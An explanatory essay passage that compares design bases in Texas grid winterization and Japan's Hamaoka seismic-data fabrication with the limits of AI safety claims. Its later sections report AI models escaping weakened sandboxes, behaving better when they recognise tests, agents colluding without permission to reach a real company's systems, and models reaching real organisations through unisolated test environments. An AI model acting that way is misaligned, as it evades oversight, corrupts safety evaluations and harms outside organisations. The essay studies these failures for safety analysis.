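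ERCOT scores past storms with a severity factor of its own. Kezell's figures for the share of dispatchable capacity (mainly gas, coal and nuclear) that was out of service at the worst moment show a large improvement, but also how mild the later storms were:

| Storm | Date | Severity factor | Peak outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uri | February 2021 | 2,886.5 | 33.1% |
| Landon | February 2022 | 323.5 | 12.6% |
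| Elliott | December 2022 | 763 | 18.6% |
| Heather | January 2024 | 1,200 | 10.5% |
| Enzo | January 2025 | 475 | 9.9% |
| Kingston | February 2025 | 466.5 | 7.7% |
| Fern | January 2026 | 722 | 7.1% |

By this measure Fern was a quarter as severe as Uri, and outages were about a fifth as high. Those two storms are weak evidence about winterization, because less cold should break fewer plants anyway. Elliott is a better comparison with Fern. It was about as severe and came in the second winter of inspections, yet it took out more than twice the share of the fleet. Heather was much more severe than Elliott and still did less damage. Storms differ in ways that one index can't capture, and ERCOT has an interest in showing that its programme works, but the improvement looks real.

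Plants' protections remain untested in storms more severe than Heather, which reached only 42% of Uri's severity. Outages may not rise gradually as storms get worse, because plants that all protect themselves to the same weather percentile could fail together just beyond it.

The table also leaves out wind, solar and batteries. Kezell lists "Icing and Cold Limits" as the dominant cause of failures among wind and solar plants during Fern, so blade ice, which no temperature limit covered in 2021, is still a leading problem. Pipelines also restricted gas deliveries, and ERCOT kept 340 MW running by calling on plants it pays to hold reserve fuel.

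The transmission system had one close call. After a large unit in central Texas tripped, power flows out of south Texas briefly exceeded a reliability limit, and ERCOT declared a local transmission emergency that lasted almost 13 hours. An old gas unit near San Antonio helped relieve the lines. ERCOT was paying to keep it open, and its repairs had finished shortly before the storm. Demand was also lower than ERCOT had forecast, because clouds kept some areas warmer and many schools and businesses closed.

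Outside Texas, assessments were mixed. FERC said its review with NERC found better preparation and coordination in that winter's Arctic cold. Patel (2026) reports in *Five Winters After Uri* that the US system as a whole ran "very close to the edge" during Fern.

### Are the reserves shrinking?

Protecting plants better is not enough if demand grows faster than supply. NERC and the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank that campaigns for more gas, coal and nuclear power, have very different outlooks for the winter of 2026–27.

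NERC's November 2026 assessment put the North American grid "on better footing" than a year earlier (Walton, 2026, *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*). It warned about fuel and transmission in parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England. iEnergeia, a Greek energy site relaying US coverage, reports that the number of areas at elevated risk fell from seven to three, with only the Carolinas left in the United States, and that Texas was among the leaders in adding both gas plants and batteries. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, said the grid still faced "serious reliability risks" in winter (Walton, 2026, *Most generators prepared for extreme cold, but risks remain*).

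The Foundation's energy project, Life:Powered (2026), argues that the Texas problem "is getting worse, not better". By its count, installed capacity grew by 63 GW between 2021 and 2026, but gas, coal and nuclear capacity grew by only 2.1 GW. Output that ERCOT could count on grew by 9.3 GW while expected peak demand grew by 13 GW, so the reserve margin fell from 17.5% to 10.1%.

The dispute over the coming winter is about batteries. ERCOT now expects them to supply 58% of their capacity at the peak hour, up from 26% a year earlier. The new figure gives the same margin as last winter, while the old one would reduce it to 6.7%. Life:Powered points out that batteries averaged only about 6% of their capacity during the worst night of Fern. This is weak evidence of what they could have supplied, because demand never exceeded 75 GW and ERCOT did not need more from them. The group concedes that they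 could have supplied somewhat more. Its underlying point is still sound, because batteries work very well for a cold morning but poorly for a cold week. Unless it can recharge during the outage period, a battery that holds two hours of full output can average at most 17% of its capacity over a 12-hour night, and under 3% over the 70 hours that Texans spent with rolling or continuous outages in 2021.

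The margin and the outage rate have to be read together. If the margins are counted before breakdowns, as ERCOT counted its resources in 2020, the share of peak demand that the grid can meet is roughly

(1 + margin) × (1 − outage rate)

| Case | Margin | Outage rate | Share of demand met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Uri, with Uri's outages | 17.5% | 33.1% | 79% |
| Last winter, with Fern's outages | 10.1% | 7.1% | 102% |
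| This winter, with Fern's outages | 6.7% | 7.1% | 99% |
| This winter, with Elliott's outages | 6.7% | 18.6% | 87% |

The calculation is crude because it applies the outage rate of conventional plants to everything and uses Life:Powered's pessimistic margins. Even with those margins, Texas is far better placed than in 2021 if its plants perform as they did during Fern. The smaller margin matters because nobody knows what the outage rate would be in a storm as severe as Uri.

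NERC and the Foundation also differ partly because they look at different years. NERC assesses one winter at a time. Life:Powered's *How to Solve ERCOT's Winter Reliability Problem* models a 1-in-10-year storm in 2030 and finds more than 40 hours of outages, reaching 18 GW at worst. The group's remedy would favour the plants it campaigns for. Under a 2023 state law, generators that connect from 2027 onwards must meet a reliability standard, but the state measures compliance only when fast reserves fall to 3,000 MW, which Life:Powered says has not happened in two years. The group wants the state to check the 100 tightest hours of every year instead. That seems a good idea whatever one thinks of wind farms, because otherwise the rule is first tested in an emergency.

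NERC's assessment for the winter of Uri gave Texas a margin of 49.8%, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on NERC's optimism. The Foundation's forecast depends on assumptions about what investors will build by 2030, and those assumptions could easily be wrong in either direction.

### Hamaoka and whether anyone can check a stricter basis

Japan's 2013 standards raised the design basis, but plant owners still calculate it. The Hamaoka plant, about 200 km west of Tokyo, is in an area where seismologists expect a huge Nankai Trough earthquake, and its reactors have been shut since 2011. Its owner, Chubu Electric Power, applied to the NRA to restart Unit 4 in February 2014 and Unit 3 in June 2015. To set the design ground motion, the company simulated earthquake waves using computer models of nearby faults.

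Chubu told the NRA that for each case it generated 20 sets of waves and used the set closest to their average as the representative wave. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that a committee of outside lawyers found employees had instead chosen the representative wave first, then picked 19 others that made it look average. The committee found improper practices, including false explanations and concealment, in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

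*Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion* (Kamisawa, 2026), by a writer for the anti-nuclear group CNIC, gives more detail from Chubu's own report of March 2026. From about 2012, staff repeatedly generated sets of 20 waves until a suitable wave came out as the representative. After May 2018 they also worked backwards from a chosen wave, as the lawyers describe. The company attributed at least 105 cases to repeated drawing and, from interviews, 80 to working backwards, and could not classify 77. These add up to more than 225, so the categories must overlap.

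The difference between the methods is large. Suppose that simulated waves vary by 20% around their true mean, following a normal distribution (an invented figure). The average of 20 honest waves then misses the mean by about

20% / √20 ≈ 4.5%

If staff repeat the draw ten times and keep the lowest average, they end up about 7% below the true mean. With a hundred repeats, they end up 11% below. If they take the lowest wave out of 20 and then look for 19 others to go with it, they end up about 37% below.

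A reviewer could have caught the larger manipulation by running the same simulation with new random numbers, because a gap of 37% is more than eight times the normal error. A gap of 7% would not stand out in a single case, but a hundred cases that all came out low would. Kamisawa argues that the NRA should at least have checked the supporting data and how the company had produced it. The NRA can't recompute everything an applicant submits, but recomputing a small random sample would have been enough.

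The NRA's strictness seems to have led to the worse method. In May 2018 it asked Chubu to assume that earthquakes could start 5 km below the surface instead of 8 km, a harsher case for a fault just west of the site. Chubu says this request prompted staff to start working backwards. Kamisawa suspects they wanted to keep the results from going much above 1,200 gal, the design value already set for the western part of the site, though he calls this a guess. The published result for that fault was 1,115 gal.

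Management pressure contributed to the manipulation. According to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026), top managers had made an early restart a key target and harshly reprimanded the team handling the application over delays, although the committee did not link the president or chairman directly to the manipulation. World Nuclear News reports that senior management dismissed concerns raised by whistleblowers inside the company in 2019 and 2021. The NRA suspended its screening in December 2025, more than eleven years after the first application, following a tip from a whistleblower.

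The review missed the problem with the waves for over a decade, until a person with inside knowledge found it. Still, the reactors were off the whole time, because the 2013 standards do not let a plant restart until the regulator is satisfied. Before 2011, TEPCO kept running Fukushima Daiichi while the JSCE studied the plant's tsunami risk. A rule that puts the burden of delay on the owner protects the public even when the checking is poor, but it also gives the owner a strong reason to cheat.

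Chubu announced on 14 September 2026 that it would withdraw both applications, and its president and chairman resigned. On 6 November the industry ministry ordered the company to improve its operations and submit a plan to prevent a recurrence, according to The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear plant operator Chubu Electric ordered to improve operations*. Chubu intends to apply again. The NRA would then have to review the same calculation from the same owner, and it could rerun a few of the simulations with very little effort.

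## How the limits of an AI safety claim are defined

Like Chubu, which simulated its own earthquakes, AI developers mostly test their own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, ran most of the tests reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house. In a system card, a developer reports how it tested a model before release and what it concluded.

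A developer's claim that a model cannot help anyone make a new kind of weapon holds only under certain conditions, such as the tools the model had during the tests and the skill of the people the developer had in mind. The safety envelope is the set of conditions under which the developer argues that the claim holds. It is roughly equivalent to the design basis of a power station.

### The parts of a safety envelope

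| Part | What the developer has to specify | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which snapshot, after which training | A later snapshot may be more capable |
| Tools and internet access | What the model can run, read and send | A model that can only write text cannot log in to a server |
| Length of task | How long the model works without a person checking | Mistakes and risky shortcuts have more time to add up |
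| Number of agents | How many copies work at once, and whether they exchange messages | Several copies may finish a task that one cannot |
| Elicitation | How hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability | Better prompts or extra training may reveal ability that the tests missed |
| Safeguards | Which filters, refusals and monitoring are switched on | The same model can be harmless with them and dangerous without |
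| Users and attackers | Who has access, and how skilled and patient they are | A safeguard that stops an amateur may not stop an expert |
| Period of validity | The date or event after which the developer must test again | Tools and techniques improve after the tests |

Naming the model version may not be enough to define a claim's limits, because developers can turn one model into several products. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, with stronger biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Fable. When those safeguards block a request to Fable, Anthropic answers it with an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A Fable customer may receive answers from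 any of three models, so a safety claim about the service has to cover all three.

The test environment can affect how a result should be interpreted. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and the model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. The 3.1% is therefore useful mainly for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often the model escapes during ordinary work.

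Elicitation depends partly on what the testers receive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) reports that it had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning, along with a guide to setting up OpenAI's software for running the model. Even so, the task length it measured depended heavily on its scoring decisions.

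A failed attempt to elicit an ability is weak evidence in the same way as an empty tsunami record. Suppose the model has the ability and each method of elicitation has a 10% chance of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance that ten methods all miss it is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

and the testers would need 29 methods to bring that below 5%. Real methods resemble one another, so the true chance of a miss is probably higher.

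Developers rarely give a safety claim an expiry date, but Anthropic once came close. Its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1 gave two triggers for new testing: a model with at least four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), or six months of accumulated progress in fine-tuning and elicitation. Such a rule works only if the developer compares each model with the last one it tested in full. If effective compute triples in each of two successive models, neither increase reaches the fourfold trigger, even though the second model has nine times the effective compute of the last one tested. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since.

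### Self-driving cars and general models

Engineers of self-driving cars already write lists of this kind, called operational design domains. Each one describes the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, such as road types, speed range, daylight and weather. A car whose domain excludes heavy rain can detect the rain and pull over, or hand control to a driver.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call any region of operation in which a system stays safe a viability domain. They compare these domains with the protection limits of a nuclear reactor, which cover pressure, temperature, radiation and flow. Engineers can keep a reactor within these limits with only a few measurements and a fairly simple protection system, even if they can't follow everything that happens in the core.

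An AI developer can measure or enforce some of the conditions under which a safety claim holds. It can count agents, cap the length of a task and cut off internet access, but it has no comparable way to detect a skilled attacker who pretends to be a student.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two ways of assessing safety. Traditional engineers assess what the paper calls downstream safety, the safety of a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car means its operational design domain. Work on the most advanced AI models usually concerns upstream safety, which looks at the model apart from any particular use and asks, for example, whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

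Most harm from an AI system depends on where somebody uses it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US aviation regulator certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers. It approves software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. Under that practice, nobody could certify a general model, but a hospital could ask for approval of a system that uses one to sort patients' letters.

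### Capability thresholds

Leading AI developers mostly define the limits of their safety claims by what a model can do. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise extra precautions. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reaches the CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose skills limit the development of new weapons. The threshold for AI research is whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's research staff or dramatically accelerate their work.

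OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical one could open new routes. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework that explains how it meets Californian and EU law, but still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The risk process in the governance framework covers models that OpenAI has released externally. It covers models used only inside the company in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight.

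Google DeepMind defines critical capability levels, at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also sets alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model reaches such a level. The size of the margin between the two depends on how fast models improve between tests.

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI explicitly asks for a margin. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk and allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that missed something, and safeguards that people circumvent. The code leaves the size of the margin to the company, which is understandable because there is no agreed unit for it. But a margin without a number is hard to inspect, unlike the 0.6 m margin for the motors on the pumping station's plinth.

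TEPCO's 5.7 m design basis described the sea, whereas a capability threshold such as CB-2 describes the model. A developer can therefore defend a release in two ways. It can argue that the model falls short of the threshold, in which case elicitation is the critical part of the envelope, or it can accept that the model is past the threshold and argue that its safeguards will hold, in which case the assumed attacker is critical. Anthropic does both for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026. It treats the model as having reached CB-1 and relies on extra biological safeguards, but argues that the model falls short of CB-2.

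A developer can also change the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these system cards on his blog as thezvi, reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy reworded CB-2. The threshold used to cover a model that could significantly help people trying to make new weapons, but now covers only a model that can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists. He calls this a weakening and objects that the system card presented it as a clarification when the policy itself used the word "revision".

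The narrower wording is reasonable if a lack of such specialists is what stops people from making new weapons. But if a group has specialists and lacks time, money or laboratory skill, a model could help it a great deal without reaching the CB-2 threshold. So under the new wording, every claim that a model falls short of CB-2 depends on a condition that most readers will not know about.

### Safety cases and the design basis

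A safety case is meant to make such conditions explicit. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes an established definition that requires the case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". According to the paper, Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

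In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl and colleagues applied the idea of a safety case to advanced AI. They ask developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it does not pose unacceptable risk. They note that deployment can mean releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks. Another early proposal, by Clymer and colleagues, ties the argument to a "deployment window", which would give a safety claim an expiry date, something such claims usually lack.

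Feakins and colleagues think that most of this research uses the term "safety case" but little of the method. Their main complaint is that researchers argue for safety only at release, on the grounds that the developer looked for problems and found none. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They want the case to start before training, run until the developer retires the model, and cover decisions such as changing the training method to limit what the model learns about weapons. OpenAI addressed part of this in September 2026 with a proposal on safety cases for training.

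The complaint is fair, but the effects of a design change are easier to calculate for an aircraft than for an AI model. An engineer who thickens a wing spar can calculate how much stronger the wing will be, whereas a developer who removes some biology texts from the training data has to test the model to find out what it can still work out. Evidence from the whole life of a model would help, but AI safety claims will probably rely on tests more than aviation safety claims do.

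Bloomfield and Rushby place the nuclear design basis inside a longer sequence of work. They describe eight steps for a traditional critical system:

1. describe the environment;
2. write down what the system must do in it;
3. analyse the hazards;
4. turn the hazards into safety requirements;
5. check that the requirements deal with all the hazards;
6. specify how the system will work;
7. build it and verify that it meets the specification;
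8. argue the whole case for safety.

The design basis belongs to step 3. They describe it as the worst environmental challenges that the system must deal with.

They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, and that investigators have traced the failures to the requirements or to the analysis behind them. The aircraft met their specifications, but the specifications were wrong. The tsunami fits this pattern, but the Texas freeze fits it less well, because most of the freezing failures happened at temperatures above the minimum the owners had said their units could withstand.

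For general AI models, Bloomfield and Rushby think steps 6 and 7 are hard because nobody understands in detail how a learned model works. Steps 1 to 5 are hard because the developer doesn't know where customers will use the model, so the companies that build applications would have to carry them out. Bloomfield and Rushby found almost no trace of the whole sequence in the company and government frameworks they examined. By their count, guaranteed safe AI, a more rigorous research programme, covers only three of the eight steps and leaves out hazard analysis.

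### One claim from the Opus 5.5 card

Anthropic reports in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it has measured no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its own pace of development. The claim matters because an AI company whose models greatly speed up its own research could develop more dangerous models before anybody is ready for them. Because it includes a number, it is one of the more precise claims in the summary.

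The table lists the conditions the claim depends on and marks whether the summary states them. A condition marked "absent" may still appear elsewhere, since Anthropic gives more detail in the body of its cards. For example, the Mythos 5.1 card has a section on internal measures of acceleration.

| Condition | Status | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| The model is Claude Opus 5.5 | Stated | The snapshot is not named |
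| The acceleration is Anthropic's own | Stated | Other companies are outside the claim |
| The line is at 2× | Stated | |
| What counts as the pace of development | Absent | Code, experiments and better models give different figures |
| The period that serves as the baseline | Absent | Twice as fast as 2024 is not twice as fast as 2026 |
| How long an acceleration must last to be "sustained" | Absent | |
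| How to separate AI's share from new staff and computers | Implied | "AI-attributable" presupposes a method |
| Tools, internet access, task length and number of agents | Implied | Whatever Anthropic's staff normally use |
| Staff already use the model nearly as well as they ever will | Implied | This is the elicitation condition |
| Which safeguards apply to staff | Absent | They may differ from those for customers |
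| Nobody steals the model and uses it for research elsewhere | Implied | This is the attacker condition |
| When Anthropic will measure again | Absent | |

Anthropic states three of the twelve conditions in the summary. The undefined pace of development may be the most serious gap, because AI speeds up different parts of research by very different amounts. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day into its products and tools in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree, and he notes that nobody else checked the mathematics.

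A simpler calculation than Kwa's shows how the choice of measure changes the answer. Let C be the amount of code a researcher produces, W all other work, such as reading and planning, and a the weight of code in research:

output = C^a × W^(1 − a)

If code increases eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^a, where a is the weight of code. That factor is 2 when the weight is one third and about 2.8 when it is one half. Better models also require computing power for experiments. If computing power counts as much as researchers' output and does not grow, the 2.8 falls to its square root, about 1.7. With these invented weights, one company could truthfully report an acceleration of 8×, 2.8× or 1.7×, and only the last is below the threshold.

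Anthropic adds that external testing produced findings consistent with its conclusion. METR did that testing, and the conditions are described in a summary that Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit. METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, but did not intend to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policy. Five tasks can reveal weaknesses that would stop a model from replacing researchers, but they can't measure how fast a company is working. The findings are therefore consistent with Anthropic's conclusion but don't add much support for it.

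In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February argument about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

The same issue came up with Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of that model's card, thezvi objected that Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed. He writes that a few days earlier, METR had estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by about 1.9×, and potentially by up to 3×.

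Part of this dispute is about model versions. METR's estimate was for a newer internal model, and the model it tested was an early version of the one behind Mythos 5.2, stronger at AI research than the released version. This difference supports Anthropic's position on what Mythos 5.2 can do, but it helps much less on how fast the company is moving, because its staff use the newer model too. The central estimate is just below 2×, so METR did not show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. But the range reaches 3×, and Mowshowitz seems right that this is a poor basis for confidence that it hasn't.

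### Why write the limits down?

The best argument for explicit limits is that they let other people find mistakes. FERC and NERC could not have shown that Texas generators failed at temperatures they were supposed to withstand if the owners had not stated those temperatures. Likewise, the dispute over Mythos 5.2 is possible because Anthropic's claim included a figure, 2×. If the claim had said only "dramatic", each side could have kept using its own definition.

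The CB-2 threshold is harder to argue about. Anthropic had outside teams, including experts on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), use Mythos 5.2 for scientific tasks. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, a rise of nearly 80% between releases seven weeks apart. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model has not reached CB-2, but asks what number would have changed the company's mind. Without such a number, a series of modest improvements could take a model past the threshold without any single release appearing to cross it.

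Explicit limits also help customers. A bank that wants to run 50 agents for a week can compare that plan with the test conditions. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Anthropic has extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, "though it still has limits". The bank would need to know where those limits are, such as how many hours the longer tasks lasted.

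The main objection to listing the conditions a safety claim covers is that a general model has no natural list of them. A car is driven on roads in known kinds of weather, and a power station stays on one site, but a general model may be used for tax returns and then for a chemistry question that nobody has asked before. Any list would therefore be somewhat arbitrary, and a reader might mistake it for a complete one. Testing every combination of conditions would also be impractical, since only three settings for each of the eight parts in the first table give 3^8 = 6,561 combinations.

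Developers can test fewer combinations by choosing the harshest one, with every tool, the longest tasks and no safeguards. This works if risk always rises as conditions get harsher, as it usually does with water depth in a flood. Risk probably also rises with more tools and longer tasks, though nobody has shown that this holds for all eight parts together.

The objection also applies less to some operating conditions than to others. A developer cannot list every request that people will make, but it controls the model version, the tools, the number of agents, the length of a task and the safeguards, at least while the model runs on the developer's own computers. It can set limits on these, enforce them in software and test the model up to them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar practice in engineering, where designers constrain the world to fit the engineering models they can analyse.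 Such limits also prevent customers from using the model in some harmless ways. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option, because anyone can then run the model without the limits.

Limits on what users and attackers might do remain difficult to define. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that assuming the worst case is a plausible approach when the environment is unknown, but they complain that the international commitments on AI safety made in Seoul in 2024 don't explain how the cases were chosen. A developer could at least describe the attacker it assumed, including the attacker's skill, money and time, without publishing details of a safeguard's weaknesses that would help real attackers. The 1960 Chilean tsunami was a poor choice for TEPCO's licence, but because the company had recorded it, the IAEA could later work out what the company had left out.

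## What lies outside those limits, and how far the comparison holds

The failures at Fukushima Daiichi and in Texas were of four kinds: a hazard exceeded the design basis, equipment was weaker than its owner claimed, a condition nobody had listed caused damage, or something the system relied on failed first. Each kind has an AI counterpart documented in 2026, though some of the cases fit more than one kind.

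### Tasks longer than the tests

METR measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete, counted as the time a human expert would need. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Since 8 May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

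The main problem is a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, the total rose from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of those take an expert eight hours or more. Suppose that a model can do half of all tasks of that length, and that the 31 are a random sample of them. The standard error of the measured success rate is then

√(0.25 / 31) ≈ 9 percentage points

so the result could easily be anywhere from 32% to 68%. METR runs each task six times, but this helps less than it seems to, because a model tends to succeed every time at some tasks and fail every time at others. For GPT-5, about a third of the tasks near its horizon were certain successes and another third were certain failures. If the remaining third are coin tosses, six runs per task reduce the error to about 7.6 points, and no number of runs can bring it below 7.3.

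A customer who gives a model two weeks' work is therefore outside the tested range. That need not cause any harm, just as the shaking at Fukushima Daiichi exceeded its design value without disabling the plant. It is a problem, though, for a developer who argues that a model is safe because it can't finish long projects by itself. To support that argument, the developer needs a test the model fails. If the model passes nearly every test, the results give only a lower bound on its ability, just as a tide gauge that stops at 5 m gives the same reading for a 6 m wave and a 15 m one.

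METR's figures can also overstate what AI agents can do, because its tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse on messier work. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can safely work alone.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety test overstates a model's real capacity if the model behaves better because it recognises the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

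In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 37 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could tell test conversations from real ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The researchers then gave 35 of the models 200 harmful requests in several wordings. The models complied with the original wording 18.0% of the time on average. They complied 13.2% of the time when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real.

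Mentioning grading made the models look safer, but mentioning that the situation was real did so slightly more. In a few models, calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance, in one case by 30 points. These figures support the conclusion that a test's wording can move the result by several points and that the direction varies. That is weaker than the claim by Nayan and colleagues that test results are an optimistic upper bound on safety. Only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and wording showed a statistically significant effect, and the models were much smaller than the leading ones.

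There is less evidence on leading models, but it is more worrying. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) because the model so often said it was being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with recognising tests. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer open-weight models say more often that they are being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety.

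Running more tests does not solve the problem. Suppose that a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves 1% of the time when it notices nothing. The measured rate is

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1% = 0.2%

Ten thousand tests would produce about 20 failures, while the same number of real conversations would produce 100. Running more tests would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

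Tests can also err in the opposite direction and overstate the risk. In September, Anthropic reported on a simulated cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Both models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. Anthropic cannot tell how often they would do the same in a real setting.

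Capacity can also fall below the claim simply because somebody left a safeguard off. In May 2025 Anthropic began using filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. This is the closest AI counterpart to the bare tube in a Texas power plant. Better tests of the model would not have found the gap, but checking which conversations the filters covered would have.

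### Agents working together

OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that AI agents it had meant to work separately in a cybersecurity evaluation cooperated without permission and gained access to a real company's systems.

Most safety tests examine one agent at a time, and the results do not carry over to a group that shares what it learns. Suppose that each agent has a 0.1% chance of finding a way around some restriction. A test of single agents would put the risk at 0.1%. If 1,000 agents each try and tell one another what they find, the chance that all of them end up with the method is

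1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

Refusals have the same weakness. OpenAI reports that some agents declined to take part. But if each of 1,000 agents independently refuses 99% of the time, the chance that all of them refuse is less than 1 in 20,000.

OpenAI already trained and sold systems in which several agents work on one task, so cooperation itself was no surprise. But its precautions did not cover agents with different tasks finding their own way to cooperate. Similarly, owners of Texas wind turbines knew about ice but stated their turbines' limits as temperatures. An internal team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating in this way in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant the communication was.

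### Tests that relied on isolation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to three real organisations because test environments that the company believed were closed to the internet were connected to it.

Developers switch off a model's cybersecurity filters in such evaluations to measure its full ability. This is reasonable while the model is isolated, but it makes isolation the only protection for everyone else. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". An outside partner had built the environments, and neither company knew about the open connection. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers often draw the boundary of a complex system too narrowly. Here the boundary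 had to include the partner's network settings, much as the boundary of a gas-fired power plant has to include the wells that supply it.

Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is closed. It wants them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than statements about the environment, which may be false. Testers should also check that each task has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution elsewhere.

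OpenAI's figures support that last precaution. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore

(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Weak dependency explains only part of the Anthropic incidents. In July the company judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had revised that view and identified two faults in the models' behaviour, which it called biased reasoning and recklessness. Mythos 5 had kept stating that its environment was simulated despite considerable evidence that it was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.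 The isolation failed first, and the model then showed less restraint than the pre-release tests had suggested.

### The comparison as an argument

The comparison between power plants and AI models comes down to a short argument:

1. People assess safety under assumed conditions.
2. Real conditions will sometimes differ from the assumed ones.
3. Some flaws show only when they do.
4. Passing the assessment is therefore limited evidence of safety.
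5. Preparation must therefore not depend on having predicted the event.

Almost nobody would dispute the claim about assumed conditions. A developer can correctly reply that monitoring after release usefully assesses the model in real conditions, but monitoring provides evidence only about conditions that have already occurred.

Anthropic's records give a rough idea of how often a mismatch does harm. Its first review covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and found six that reached real organisations, or one in 23,500. At that rate, 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of including at least one such run. The estimate is crude because four of the six runs came from the same exercise, and the review missed a further incident from January. It is probably also out of date, because Anthropic has changed its models and test environments.

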